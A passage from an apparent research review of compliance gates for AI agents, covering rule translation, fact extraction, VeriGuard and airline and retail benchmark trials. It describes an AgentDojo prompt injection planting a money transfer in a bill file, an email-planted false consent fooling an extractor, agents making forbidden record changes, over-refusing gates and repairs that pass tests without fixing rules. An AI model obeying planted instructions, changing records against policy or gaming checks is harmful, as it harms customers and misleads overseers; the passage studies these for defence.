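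| Rules | Translating model | No repair | Start again | Repair one step | Repair one step, Claude choosing the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | – |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% | – |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

GPT-5.2 chose badly because it identified the first step as faulty in 83% of rounds on traffic rules and 97% of rounds on wildlife rules. The prompt included an instruction to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When the researchers removed that instruction, the model identified the first step as faulty far less often.

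The encodings may have improved by less than these gains. With Claude on the traffic rules, about three-quarters of the repairs changed the description or the second formula and left the first formula, the one a checker would use, as it was. Such a repair makes the test pass without making the encoded rule more accurate.

Amrollahi and colleagues also checked 25 of Claude's translations by hand. One researcher judged each first formula without knowing whether its round trip had succeeded. The researcher found 13 of the 14 formulas that had passed to be faithful, and 8 of the 11 that had failed, so most of the failures were false alarms. The other four formulas had minor errors. A difference this large between the two groups would arise by chance about one time in five. In a separate comparison by a small language model, passing rules looked closer to the original text than failing ones, but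 this model is unreliable on legal text.

None of the repair methods worked for 26 of the rules. Some rules needed a concept that the fixed vocabulary lacked. Others had nested conditions, which the two translations grouped differently with "and" and "or", the same confusion that occurred with the German traffic rules. In rules with exceptions, the description could restate an exception as a positive rule, reversing its meaning. In the last group, a numerical limit depended on another fact, and the translation dropped the dependency.

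The experiment treated each rule as complete in itself. But the translators of the British Nationality Act had to revise earlier rules when they reached later sections, and a round trip on one section cannot show that such revisions are needed.

### Generated tests and approved conditions

ToolGuard, a system by Zwerdling and colleagues, tests encoded rules like other software. As Yu and colleagues describe it, a model writes code to guard each tool, along with examples of requests that comply with the policy and requests that violate it. ToolGuard turns the examples into tests and has the model rewrite the code until it passes them. The final code is scored on a separate set of 61 hand-written tests.

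Generated tests catch code that contradicts its own examples, such as the secretary rule. They are less useful when the model has misread the policy. A model that misreads the policy as barring basic economy passengers from changing cabin will probably write code that refuses the change and a test that expects the refusal. Hand-written tests help only if their author has read the policy more carefully than the model, and the people who wrote the airline rules for Yu and colleagues made the same mistake.

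AutoCedar, the system by Vatsa and colleagues, asks a reviewer to approve the meaning of each sentence before a model writes the policy. The reviewer can be a person or another model. In their music-sharing example, band members may download any track, the producer may also download any track, and nobody may download a track under embargo. AutoCedar proceeds as follows:

1. A model proposes the vocabulary, such as "member of the album's band", and the reviewer approves it.
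2. The model maps out which requests each sentence affects. "The producer may also download" could mean that being the producer is enough, or that only a band member who is also the producer may download. The reviewer approves one reading.
3. For each sentence, the model writes a short condition in Cedar. The reviewer sees it in plain English beside the original sentence.
4. Code combines the approved conditions into floors, which are requests that the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow.
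5. The model writes the policy, and Cedar's analyser checks it against every floor and ceiling.

In this example, one floor contains band members' downloads of tracks that are not under embargo, and another contains the producer's downloads of those tracks. The ceiling allows those downloads and no others. If the model's policy omits the embargo, the analyser finds an embargoed track that the policy would let someone download. AutoCedar returns that case to the model with an instruction to tighten the policy. The model cannot change the floors or ceilings to make its policy pass.

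If it is unclear from the policy document whether its list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer. If the reviewer says it is incomplete, the final policy may allow or deny the cases that the document does not cover.

Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 tasks for which they had correct policies. It produced a policy equivalent to the correct one in 178 cases (89%), while the same model writing policies directly did so in 132 (66%). They also tested both methods on 316 requests derived from requirements in healthcare, education and conference management. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of them, and its policies decided 268 correctly. Direct generation's vocabulary could express 253, but its policies decided only 109 correctly, so most of its failures came from the rules rather than the vocabulary.

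The analyser proves only that the policy fits the conditions the reviewer approved. If the reviewer accepts a "band member" role that does not specify the band, the verified policy will contain that mistake.

The methods differ mainly in what they compare the encoded rule with:

| Method | Compares the rule with | Can find | Can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NOMOS checks | The list of tools | Rules that cannot operate | Any rule that operates but has the wrong meaning |
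| Replay | Calls in successful runs | Rules that refuse most legitimate requests | Missed violations and rare actions |
| ToolGuard | Tests written by a model | Code that contradicts the tests | A misreading shared by the code and the tests |
| Round trip | A second translation | Rules that the model translates inconsistently | An error in the first translation that the second repeats |
| AutoCedar | Conditions that a reviewer approved | Policies that depart from those conditions | A wrong condition that the reviewer approved |

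The NOMOS checks and the replay test need no further model calls, so a company can repeat them after every change to its rules. Reviewers can then spend their time comparing each encoded rule with the sentence it came from. For the calling-hours rule, they would have to notice that the code uses an area code in place of "the consumer's location".

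## Experiments on classifying facts for a rule engine

Even a correctly encoded calling-hours rule can give the wrong verdict if the engine has the wrong location or consent status for the consumer. Fact classification means deciding whether each predicate holds. This may take only a database lookup, or it may require a person or a model to read a transcript and judge its legal meaning.

### Four kinds of error

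Suppose the agent wants to telephone the consumer with the Eastern area code and the Californian address. The component that supplies the predicates, the extractor, can go wrong in four ways:

| Error | What the extractor does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misread fact | Takes the area code as her location | Missed violation: a call at 7:30 a.m. Pacific goes through |
| Missing fact | Overlooks her request for a call at 7:30 a.m. | False block: the gate refuses that call |
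| Invented fact | Records consent that she never gave | Missed violation: an early call goes through |
| Wrong legal category | Counts a voicemail as a conversation about the debt | False block: the gate refuses calls for the next seven days |

In the last row, the extractor may have transcribed the voicemail perfectly but wrongly classified it as a conversation. What counts as a conversation is a legal question, so a better transcript would not help. Recording a conversation as a voicemail is worse, because the gate then allows another call too soon and nothing starts the five-day clock for the validation notice.

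As in NOMOS, a prohibition allows an action when the fact it depends on is missing, while a precondition blocks the action. For example, a ban on calling consumers who have an attorney does not stop a call if nobody has entered the attorney's letter. An engineer could turn the ban into a precondition that someone has confirmed the consumer has no attorney, but few files contain such a confirmation, so the gate would refuse nearly every call.

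### How small error rates add up

Suppose a verdict depends on eight predicates and the extractor gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all eight are right in 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of cases. To get all eight right 99% of the time, the extractor would need about 99.9% accuracy on each.

Errors aren't independent when several predicates come from the same source. One wrong address gives the wrong local time, the wrong day of the week and perhaps the wrong state's law. All eight predicates would be right 95% of the time if the errors always fell on the same cases, and 60% of the time if no two errors ever fell on the same case. A wrong predicate doesn't always change the verdict. For example, consent makes no difference to the calling-hours rule at 10 a.m.

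The share of blocks that are correct also depends on how often the agent breaks the rules. Suppose that 1% of proposed calls are violations, and that the gate has 95% sensitivity (it blocks 95% of violations) and 95% specificity (it allows 95% of lawful calls). Out of 10,000 proposed calls:

| | Violations | Lawful calls | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Allowed | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

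Only 95 of the 590 blocks, or 16%, are correct. Perfect sensitivity would raise this share to 17%, while a specificity of 99.9% would raise it to about 91%. Violations made up 66.3% of the record changes by the airline agent that Yu and colleagues tested without a safeguard, and at that rate 97% of the same gate's blocks would be correct. A checker's results on a benchmark full of violations are therefore a poor guide to how many false blocks it would cause for an agent that mostly follows the rules.

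### Tax cases with known facts

SARA, a set of 376 invented cases about US tax law, lets researchers measure fact extraction separately. In 276 cases, the question is whether a statement about a taxpayer is correct. In the other 100, it is how much tax someone owes. Experts translated nine sections of the tax code, the facts of each case and the questions into Prolog. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) reports that Prolog answers every question correctly using these translations. If researchers keep the experts' rules but have a model translate the case, any wrong answer must come from the model's translation.

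*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) compared three methods on the 100 questions about amounts. The model either calculated the tax directly, translated both the statutes and the case into Prolog, or translated only the case and relied on the hand-written rules. For the third method, the model received five similar cases with their correct translations. "No answer" means the program failed or ran for more than ten seconds.

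| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Direct | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | Facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Direct | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Rules and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | Facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Direct | 74 | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Facts only | 40 | 16 | 44 |

With correct rules and an engine that applied them perfectly, the two OpenAI models still failed on 13 or 14 cases in 100. A failure doesn't always mean that the model misunderstood the case, because the hand-written rules expect each kind of fact in one particular form, and a model may choose another reasonable form that the rules don't recognise. The worked examples show the model which form to use, so they probably account for some of the improvement over the other methods. Experts have to translate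 the statutes and sample cases to create these examples.

A later study covers newer models and both kinds of question. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested 12 models, the newest from late 2025. The table gives the range of their scores:

| Question | Model answers directly | Model supplies facts, Prolog applies hand-written rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
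| How much tax is due | 8–82% | 72–90% |
| Yes or no, with calculation | 80–99% | 90–98% |
| Yes or no, without calculation | 83–92% | 76–81% |

Every model did better with Prolog than without it on the first kind of question, and worse on the last. Questions of the last kind, such as whether one person is another's dependent, involve no arithmetic for the engine to do, and most of the difficulty lies in describing the case correctly. Many compliance rules are more like these questions than like a tax calculation.

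The direct scores may also be too high, because the models had probably seen SARA in training. Kordjamshidi and colleagues asked each model to pick the original wording of a case from a list that also contained paraphrases. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90.5% and GPT-4o at least 24.5%. The researchers then changed the amounts in both the rules and the cases. On yes-or-no questions with calculation, GPT-5's direct score fell from 98% to 73%, while its score with Prolog stayed at 95%. Some of the fall may be due to the wrong amounts in the new questions, which differed from the right ones by only 1% to 5%.

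Models have improved quickly on SARA. The 2023 study left out the questions about amounts because GPT-3 handled large numbers so badly, and GPT-5.1 now answers 82% of them directly. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests that includes SARA, notes that real statutory questions usually have no strictly binary answer. SARA's creators also edited the statutes to make them unambiguous, so its scores show how well models extract facts when the law is unusually clear. *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025), which tested a multi-agent system on SARA, points out that the dataset covers only one area of law.

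### Facts, rules or arithmetic

The share of failures that come from wrong facts varies with the subject. Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, had models write both the rules and the facts in Prolog. They then sorted the errors in hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt. The ranges below cover prompts with and without worked examples:

| Cases | Wrong fact | Wrong rule | Arithmetic |
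| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SARA, amounts | 42–52% | 31–35% | 13–22% |
| SARA, yes or no | 42–45% | 47–55% | 0–12% |
| Airline baggage fees | 0–6% | 0–12% | 75–100% |
| State housing law | 0% | 94–97% | 0% |
| Immigration appeals | 0–12% | 43–77% | 0% |

Programming errors made up the rest. Typical factual errors on SARA were getting the taxpayer's filing status wrong or mistaking who depended on whom. The low figures for immigration should be read with care because a model had already reduced each appeal to a summary of the facts, which people then revised, so much of the extraction was done before the test began. Dou and colleagues also count a misinterpreted eligibility criterion as a wrong rule. If a model wrongly decides that an applicant's work is "extraordinary", researchers might disagree about whether it misread the rule or put a fact in the wrong category.

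### Putting facts into legal categories

*LexRel* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models match facts to legal categories. It lists 265 kinds of legal relation in Chinese civil law, such as particular kinds of contract or liability. Models received the facts of 1,140 real disputes, without the court's analysis. They had to name the relation, then identify its arguments: who holds the right or duty, whom or what it concerns, and what it consists of. Another model drafted the reference answers, and legal experts corrected them.

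The researchers scored models by F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. With all cases pooled, the best model, o3-mini, scored 0.762 on naming relations and 0.382 on their arguments. Its scores fell to 0.441 and 0.129 when every kind of relation counted equally, however rare, which suggests that it did better on common relations than on rare ones.

A gate's extractor would probably score higher than this, because choosing among 265 categories is harder than deciding whether one predicate holds, and o3-mini is no longer a leading model. But the gap between the two tasks matters for a gate, because an extractor may correctly find that somebody gave consent and still be wrong about who gave it, to whom, or for what.

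A legal category can also differ from the ordinary meaning of its name. Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, give the example of Marla, who is domiciled in Montana and moves to Denver for a two-year course, with no definite plans after that. US law treats her as domiciled where she lives and intends to remain "indefinitely", which in this rule means without a definite plan to leave. Her domicile is therefore Colorado, but many models answered Montana because her course lasts only two years.

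Mishra and colleagues examined each step of language models' answers to 175 multiple-choice questions on civil procedure. Most faulty steps misinterpreted the rule or the situation. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, chose the right option for 73.7% of the questions, but only 44.5% of its answers were both right and free of faulty steps.

The second figure is probably too low. GPT-4o graded the answers, and in a check against human graders it marked 86% to 94% of sound steps as sound, depending on which model had written them. GPT-4o's own answers averaged between five and six steps. If the grader's errors were independent, a faultless answer of that length would pass only 44% to 70% of the time. Human graders also found a smaller gap between choosing the right option and reasoning without fault. In a sample of 30 questions, they found that GPT-4-turbo did the first in 60% of cases and the second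 in 50%, compared with 72.5% and 41.7% when the full set was graded automatically.

### Vehicles in the park

The value of a predicate can be in doubt even when nobody has made a mistake. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the settled cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Terms with a penumbra have open texture. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that even the core depends on the rule's purpose. He asked whether the ban would stop veterans from mounting a working army truck on a pedestal as a memorial.

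A rule engine needs `is_vehicle` to be true or false for the skates. Better extraction cannot supply the value, because everyone already agrees that they are skates and the question is whether skates count as vehicles. Regulation F has the same problem with times that the collector "should know" are inconvenient. If a consumer says "mornings are hard for me", it is unclear whether that rules out 11:30. A company can replace the vague term with a precise and cautious one, such as "no calls before noon after any complaint about mornings". The rule writer then decides once, instead of leaving the decision to an extractor on every call.

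People disagree more about what a text implies than about where to find something in it. The two annotators in *Know Your Limits* agreed on 81% of their contract examples. In *What Are the Facts?* (Bendová, Knap and colleagues, 2025), pairs of law students marked the passage of a Slovak criminal verdict that describes the crime, and they agreed on 97% of verdicts. The tasks differ in other ways too, but a 99% accuracy target makes little sense for a predicate if careful readers disagree on about one example in five.

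A model's answers can vary between runs even when the law is clear. When Jurayj and colleagues had GPT-5 calculate each SARA tax bill twice, the two amounts differed in 18 of 100 cases, and GPT-4.1's differed in 45. Disagreement between runs is therefore a poor test for open texture, because it may only be noise. Agreement is also a poor sign that the law is settled, since a model may give the same answer every time to an open question, such as whether roller skates count as vehicles.

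In one small experiment, adding more models did not help with unclear cases. *Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh, 2025) compared a single model with a team of four on 200 cases under a Japanese law that limits the use of personal data to what its stated purpose requires. The four had separate roles, such as legal analyst and risk assessor. All the models were GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old.

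The single model and the team both caught every clear violation, but the single model approved only 16% of the clearly lawful cases, while the team approved 90%. On the 50 ambiguous cases, the team did no better than the single model. The researchers had assigned each ambiguous case a correct answer, so a higher score there would only have shown closer agreement with their reading.

### VeriGuard: a proved policy with extracted facts

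*VeriGuard*, from Google researchers, combines a mathematical proof about the rules with facts supplied by a model. Before the agent runs, a model writes the policy as a Python function and lists the arguments it takes. Another program then tries to prove that the function meets its conditions. The proof has this form:

```
{C_pre} p {C_post}
```

It means that if the conditions `C_pre` hold before the function `p` runs, then the conditions `C_post` hold afterwards. For the calling-hours rule, the arguments might be `local_time` and `consented`. A proof could show that, for all possible values, the function allows a call only if the time is between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. or `consented` is true.

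At runtime, a model reads text about the agent and fills in the arguments. *VeriGuard* includes the prompt for this step, which instructs the model to find a value for each required parameter but doesn't cover values missing from the text. An argument like `consented` can only be true or false, so a model that follows the instructions has to pick one even if the text never mentions consent, and the proof holds for either value.

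The text also includes the agent's own output and any available context. An agent that wrongly writes "the consumer agreed to early calls" could supply the evidence that gets its call approved. An attacker could do the same by planting that sentence in an email the agent reads.

On questions about which hospital staff may see which databases, the combined system got every decision right with three different models. On a second test, where the rules bar certain users from certain web tasks, it caught 99% to 100% of violations, and 91% to 95% of its refusals were correct.

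That second result depends on what share of the test requests were violations. The published scores imply that violations made up between 40% and 47% of requests, and that the system refused about 4% to 8% of permitted requests. If only 1% of requests were violations and the error rates stayed the same, 11% to 19% of the system's refusals would be correct.

VeriGuard also stopped every attack on Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents in ten scenarios. Without a defence, an average of 50% to 64% of the attacks succeeded. A model that judged compliance directly, without policy code, stopped every attack too, but agents completed more of their original tasks under VeriGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, they completed 63.3%, compared with 40.2% under the judge. VeriGuard also identified the violated policy to the agent and prompted it to make a new plan. When VeriGuard only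 halted the forbidden tool, agents completed 44.6% of their tasks, so most of the advantage may come from the feedback. None of these tests scored the extracted arguments separately from the final decision.

### Restricting where facts come from

NOMOS restricts evidence to tool results and the user's own words. This stops an agent from inventing consent, but the records may be wrong or out of date, and someone still has to interpret what the user said. For the debt call, a gate with this restriction would take the consumer's location from her address record, not the agent's guess. If she says she has moved to Denver, her statement conflicts with the record, and both are permitted sources. The gate can then follow the CFPB's cautious answer for conflicting locations and allow only times that are convenient in both.

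Bendová and colleagues used a stricter version of this method. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash copy the description of the crime from each Slovak verdict. A program then found the matching passage in the verdict and stored that instead of the model's text. If it found no close match, it stored nothing, so a fact the model invented would be left out. Before this matching step, only 26 of the 100 descriptions they checked were identical to the original, although most of the rest differed only slightly.

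A debt collector could likewise require the extractor to quote the words the consumer used to consent, and have a program search the transcript for them. This would catch invented quotations, but not real ones that the extractor misunderstood, such as "call me at 7:30" when the consumer meant the evening.

Facts can also be missing for technical reasons. Gemini failed to process five verdicts because they were too long or their subject, such as narcotics, triggered a safety filter. A collector's extractor might fail in the same way on a consumer's angry message, which is where a demand to stop calling is likely to appear.

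### Letting a fact be unknown

An extractor that can answer "unknown" does not have to guess. The engine then needs a logic with three values. In such a logic, "A and B" is false if either part is false, even if the other is unknown. If neither part is false and at least one is unknown, the whole is unknown. Applied to the ban on early and late calls, this gives:

| Consumer's local time | Consent to this call | Does the ban apply? | Gate |
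| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 a.m. | Unknown | No | Allow |
| 7:30 a.m. | Yes | No | Allow |
| 7:30 a.m. | No | Yes | Block |
| 7:30 a.m. | Unknown | Unknown | Hold the call and find out |

The gate needs to investigate a missing fact only when that fact could change the verdict. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) applies a similar idea to criminal law. Its system, LexGuard, matches each fact to an element the statute requires, such as conduct, intent or harm, and then an SMT solver checks whether the statute applies. If the facts conflict or an element is missing, the solver identifies the problem. This helps only with facts that the extractor reports as missing, because an element looks complete if a model has invented an intent or a consent.

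The simplest way to get a missing fact is to ask for it, as the 1986 nationality program did. An agent that is already talking to the consumer can ask which time zone she is in. But it can't call her at 7:30 a.m. to find out whether she accepts calls that early, so it has to ask a colleague or wait until 8. Where possible, the question should have a fixed set of answers, because otherwise a model has to interpret the reply and may get it wrong.

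### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain, giving no verdict and passing the case to a person. Jurayj and colleagues made their system abstain unless two attempts gave the same tax bill, and they estimated what each policy would cost. Abstaining costs $270, the official estimate of what an average American spends on filing taxes. Overstating the tax costs the excess, and understating it by a large amount costs a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. Smaller understatements cost nothing.

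| Method, with hand-written rules | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Average cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, one attempt | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1, two attempts agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |
| GPT-4.1, agrees with its direct answer | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143.10 |
| GPT-5, one attempt | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5, two attempts agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |

The second attempt removed some very expensive errors for GPT-4.1 but nearly doubled the cost for GPT-5. GPT-5's wrong answers cost an average of $2.28 per case with either one attempt or two, so the three errors that the second attempt removed apparently cost nothing, while the five extra abstentions cost $270 each. The paper's discussion attributes the $15.78 to the method with two attempts, but its results table and the arithmetic both show that it belongs to a single attempt.

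Two different methods catch more errors than the same method used twice, because they are less likely to share a mistake. When GPT-4.1's Prolog program had to match its direct answer, none of the 47 accepted answers was wrong, though with so few answers the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. The system also abstained in more than half of the cases. That is easier to accept for a tax return, which can usually wait a day for an accountant, than for an agent on a telephone call, which has only seconds to respond.

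### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Human review is harder when violations are rare. In the example of 10,000 calls, a reviewer who checks every blocked call sees 590 cases, of which 495 are lawful. After seeing about five lawful calls for every violation, the reviewer may start approving every call. If the gate blocks clear violations itself and sends reviewers only the cases with an unknown value, they have fewer cases to review and a specific question to answer about each.

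Reviewers are most useful for questions of open texture, where there is no record to look up. If a reviewer decides that "mornings are hard for me" rules out calls before noon, the company can add that decision to its encoded rules and apply it to the next consumer who says the same thing. This makes the gate consistent, although a court could still disagree with the reviewer.

Reviewing blocked calls also doesn't catch missed violations. The gate in the example allowed five violations among 9,410 calls, so a reviewer who checked allowed calls at random would have to examine about 1,900 on average to find one. Sampling works better if it focuses on calls where a mistake about a fact would change the decision, such as those whose approval depended entirely on a record of consent.

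## Trials of agents with and without a checker

A gate with accurate rules and facts can still make an agent less useful, for example if the agent gives up whenever the gate refuses an action. Trials of whole agents can measure this loss, and most of them use one of two benchmarks.

### Two benchmarks and their scores

In τ²-bench, the agent serves customers of an airline or a shop under a written policy. A second language model plays the customer, who may ask for something the policy forbids. A program then compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key (Im, 2026, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*). In many tasks the agent should refuse the request, so the key contains no change to the database.

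An agent may complete a task once and fail it the next time, so researchers run each task several times. The score pass^k estimates the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed. For a task with c successes in n runs:

```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and the benchmark averages the result over all tasks. If an agent completes a task in three of five runs, pass^1 is 60%, pass^2 is 3/10 = 30%, and pass^3 is 1/10 = 10%.

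AgentDojo tests agents against planted instructions. In one of its banking tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The file also contains a message, supposedly from the user, telling the agent to send money to the attacker's account before paying the bill. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and the attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker achieves the goal. Researchers also run the tasks without an attack and report the benign success rate, which shows how much legitimate work a defence disrupts.

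### Four handwritten gates for an airline

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four short gates for the τ²-bench airline. Each one reads the proposed call and the current database, without calling a model. The researchers counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's own solution also avoids the call:

| The gate blocks | Refusals | Correct refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
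| Cancelling a booking that is not eligible | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Changing a record the agent has not read | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Removing bags or charging the wrong fee for them | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

With gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the four gates together raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, based on 250 runs with the gates and 250 without. A repeat with 750 new runs in each condition gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Consistency improved more, with pass^5, the chance of succeeding in all five attempts at a task, rising from 8.0% to 26.0%.

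The cancellation gate accounts for nearly all of this. The researchers removed each gate in turn from a five-gate version, and success fell only without the cancellation gate. Of the baggage gate's 42 refusals, 40 were wrong, although people had written the gate by hand from the policy.

In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while no other set-up did so more than once in 16. The lie did not affect the gate because the gate took its facts from the database. In another task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted way to proceed and failed all five runs.

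### Rules compiled from the policy

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, the Datalog checker that can block a call because of the events that led to it. According to Yu and colleagues, FORGE raised success from 52 to 88 of 90 runs on six selected τ²-bench tasks. Selecting tasks can make a gate look better than it would on the full benchmark. The gates by Reddy and colleagues raised success by 12.4 percentage points on all 50 airline tasks, but by 30 points on eight tasks chosen for their many violations.

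Yu and colleagues tested their NOMOS rules on all 50 airline tasks and all 114 retail tasks. They used Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters), the model from their other experiments, and repeated the airline trial with Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters). They used a separate set of handwritten rules to count violations among the calls that change a record. The table's consistency column gives pass^5 for airline and pass^4 for retail.

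| Trial | Gate | Violating calls | Success | Consistency | Success without a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline, Gemma | No | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 39.2% | 20.0% | 32.4% |
| Airline, Gemma | Yes | 3 of 116 (2.6%) | 47.6% | 32.0% | 47.6% |
| Airline, Llama | No | 359 of 413 (86.9%) | 22.8% | 14.0% | 18.4% |
| Airline, Llama | Yes | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 46.8% | 44.0% | 46.8% |
| Retail, Gemma | No | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 52.4% | 24.6% | 41.0% |
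| Retail, Gemma | Yes | 40 of 582 (6.9%) | 50.2% | 22.8% | 47.8% |

Violations fall sharply in every trial. They also do so under the looser reading of the confirmation clause, which lets one "yes" cover several changes. Under that reading, Gemma's violation rate falls from 36.8% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 13.6% to 5.3% on retail tasks. The evidence on task success is weaker. Llama's gain is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. Gemma's gain on airline tasks is significant for pass^2 to pass^4 but not for single runs, and its small losses on retail tasks could be due to chance.

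Rules from other sources gave similar results. Gemma's success rate on the airline tasks was 42.8% with the handwritten rules and 46.4% with rules that a larger commercial model had extracted.

Winston and colleagues use an SMT solver as the gate. According to Yu and colleagues, a person guides a model in translating the policy into constraints, and the solver checks every call against them.

### Why blocking can raise task success

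Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a ticket that the policy makes non-refundable. Without a gate, the agent sends the cancellation and the booking tool carries it out, because the tool checks only that the request is well formed. The database is now wrong, so the agent fails the task even if it does everything else correctly. A gate blocks the call and returns the reason. The booking stays unchanged, and the agent can still explain the policy to the customer and pass the task.

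In the trial by Reddy and colleagues, 78% of the failures without gates were silent, meaning the database was wrong but no tool returned an error. The gain from gating was concentrated in the 26 tasks where a gate refused at least one call. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

Blocking a forbidden call improves the result only if the tool would otherwise have carried it out and left the database wrong. Many retail tools already check their own conditions, such as whether an order is still pending. On eight retail tasks, successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 64 runs when gates by Reddy and colleagues were added, partly because a bug made one gate refuse calls that the agent had corrected.

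The scorer can't detect other retail violations, such as changing the right order without asking the customer to confirm, because the final database is still correct. Without a gate, 52 of the 239 retail runs that Gemma passed contained a violation, compared with 11 of 229 with the gate. Most of this improvement disappears under the looser reading of the confirmation clause, where 47.1% of runs succeeded without a violation when there was no gate and 47.8% did with it.

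Some of the airline gain comes from the agent making fewer changes to records. Llama made 413 changes in 250 runs without the gate and 28 in 250 runs with it. It passed 117 of the gated runs, so it changed nothing in at least 89 of those. An agent that changes nothing leaves the database correct in every task where it should refuse. An airline whose customers mostly make legitimate requests would probably see a smaller gain, and might see a loss.

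The refusal message may also help by itself, since it reminds the agent of the rule. Reddy and colleagues did not compare it with a refusal that gives no reason, or test whether repeating the four rules forcefully in the prompt would work just as well.

### A trial in which gates had no significant effect

Im ran 2,160 conversations on 50 airline and 40 retail tasks, using gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini. The trial compared agents without a gate to agents with one of three levels of gating. At the first level, the gate only records failed checks. At the second, it returns a failing draft to the agent up to twice, then lets the last draft through. Only the third level blocks a call that still fails.

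In 58 of 300 airline conversations and 2 of 240 retail ones, agents without gates changed the database when the task called for no change. With the third level, the number of such airline conversations fell from 31 to 24 of 150 for gpt-4.1-mini and stayed at 27 for gpt-4.1. None of the study's eight comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. The largest tendency was toward harm, for gpt-4.1 in retail, where the gates turned 17 good outcomes into bad ones and 4 bad ones into good.

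These gates had little in common with the ones that raised success:

| | Reddy and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Im |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What decides | Handwritten code | Compiled rules | gpt-4.1-mini |
| Evidence | The database | Tool results and the customer's words | Shortened extracts from the conversation |
| Runs per airline task | 5, then 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Main outcome | Final database | Final database and violations | Whether a change occurred when the task called for one |

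The results most likely differ because of the evidence available to the checker. The model Im used as a gate received at most the last 20 messages, each cut to 800 characters. In one retail conversation, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, past the cutoff. The gate rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because nothing confirmed that the order was pending, and then ended the conversation. In another, the gate's input left out the step in which the customer proved her identity. Of the retail tool results, 59.4% were longer than the limit, compared with 27.5% of the airline tool results.

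The gates also ended only 15 of the 540 conversations at the third level by blocking a change, whereas the NOMOS gate refused 226 calls in 250 airline runs with Gemma.

Using a model as the decider does not by itself explain the result. Yu and colleagues rebuilt PolicyGuard, the judge that reads the whole dialogue, and the airline agent succeeded in 47.2% of runs with it, against 47.6% with their own gate. The quality of the judge model did matter, since pass^5 was 16% with a smaller local model as the judge and 32% with the gate.

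Im's measure could also miss some benefits, because it records only whether a change occurred when one was due. It doesn't count cases where a gate stops a wrong change in a task that needs a different one. Three runs per task are also too few to tell whether the fall from 31 to 24 is real, though a real fall of that size would be a worthwhile improvement. In all three studies, gates did not raise success in retail.

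### When a model scores the trial

A company that tests a gate on its own service has no answer key, so it may ask a model to judge the conversations. Im found that this method misses the violations a gate is meant to prevent. A gpt-4.1-mini judge passed 92.3% of the conversations that the benchmark's scorer had failed.

Im and a colleague also labelled 120 conversations by hand and found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The gpt-4.1-mini judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document, and seeing the complete conversation made almost no difference. A much stronger judge, gpt-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11. When it also received the policy, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered fully correct.

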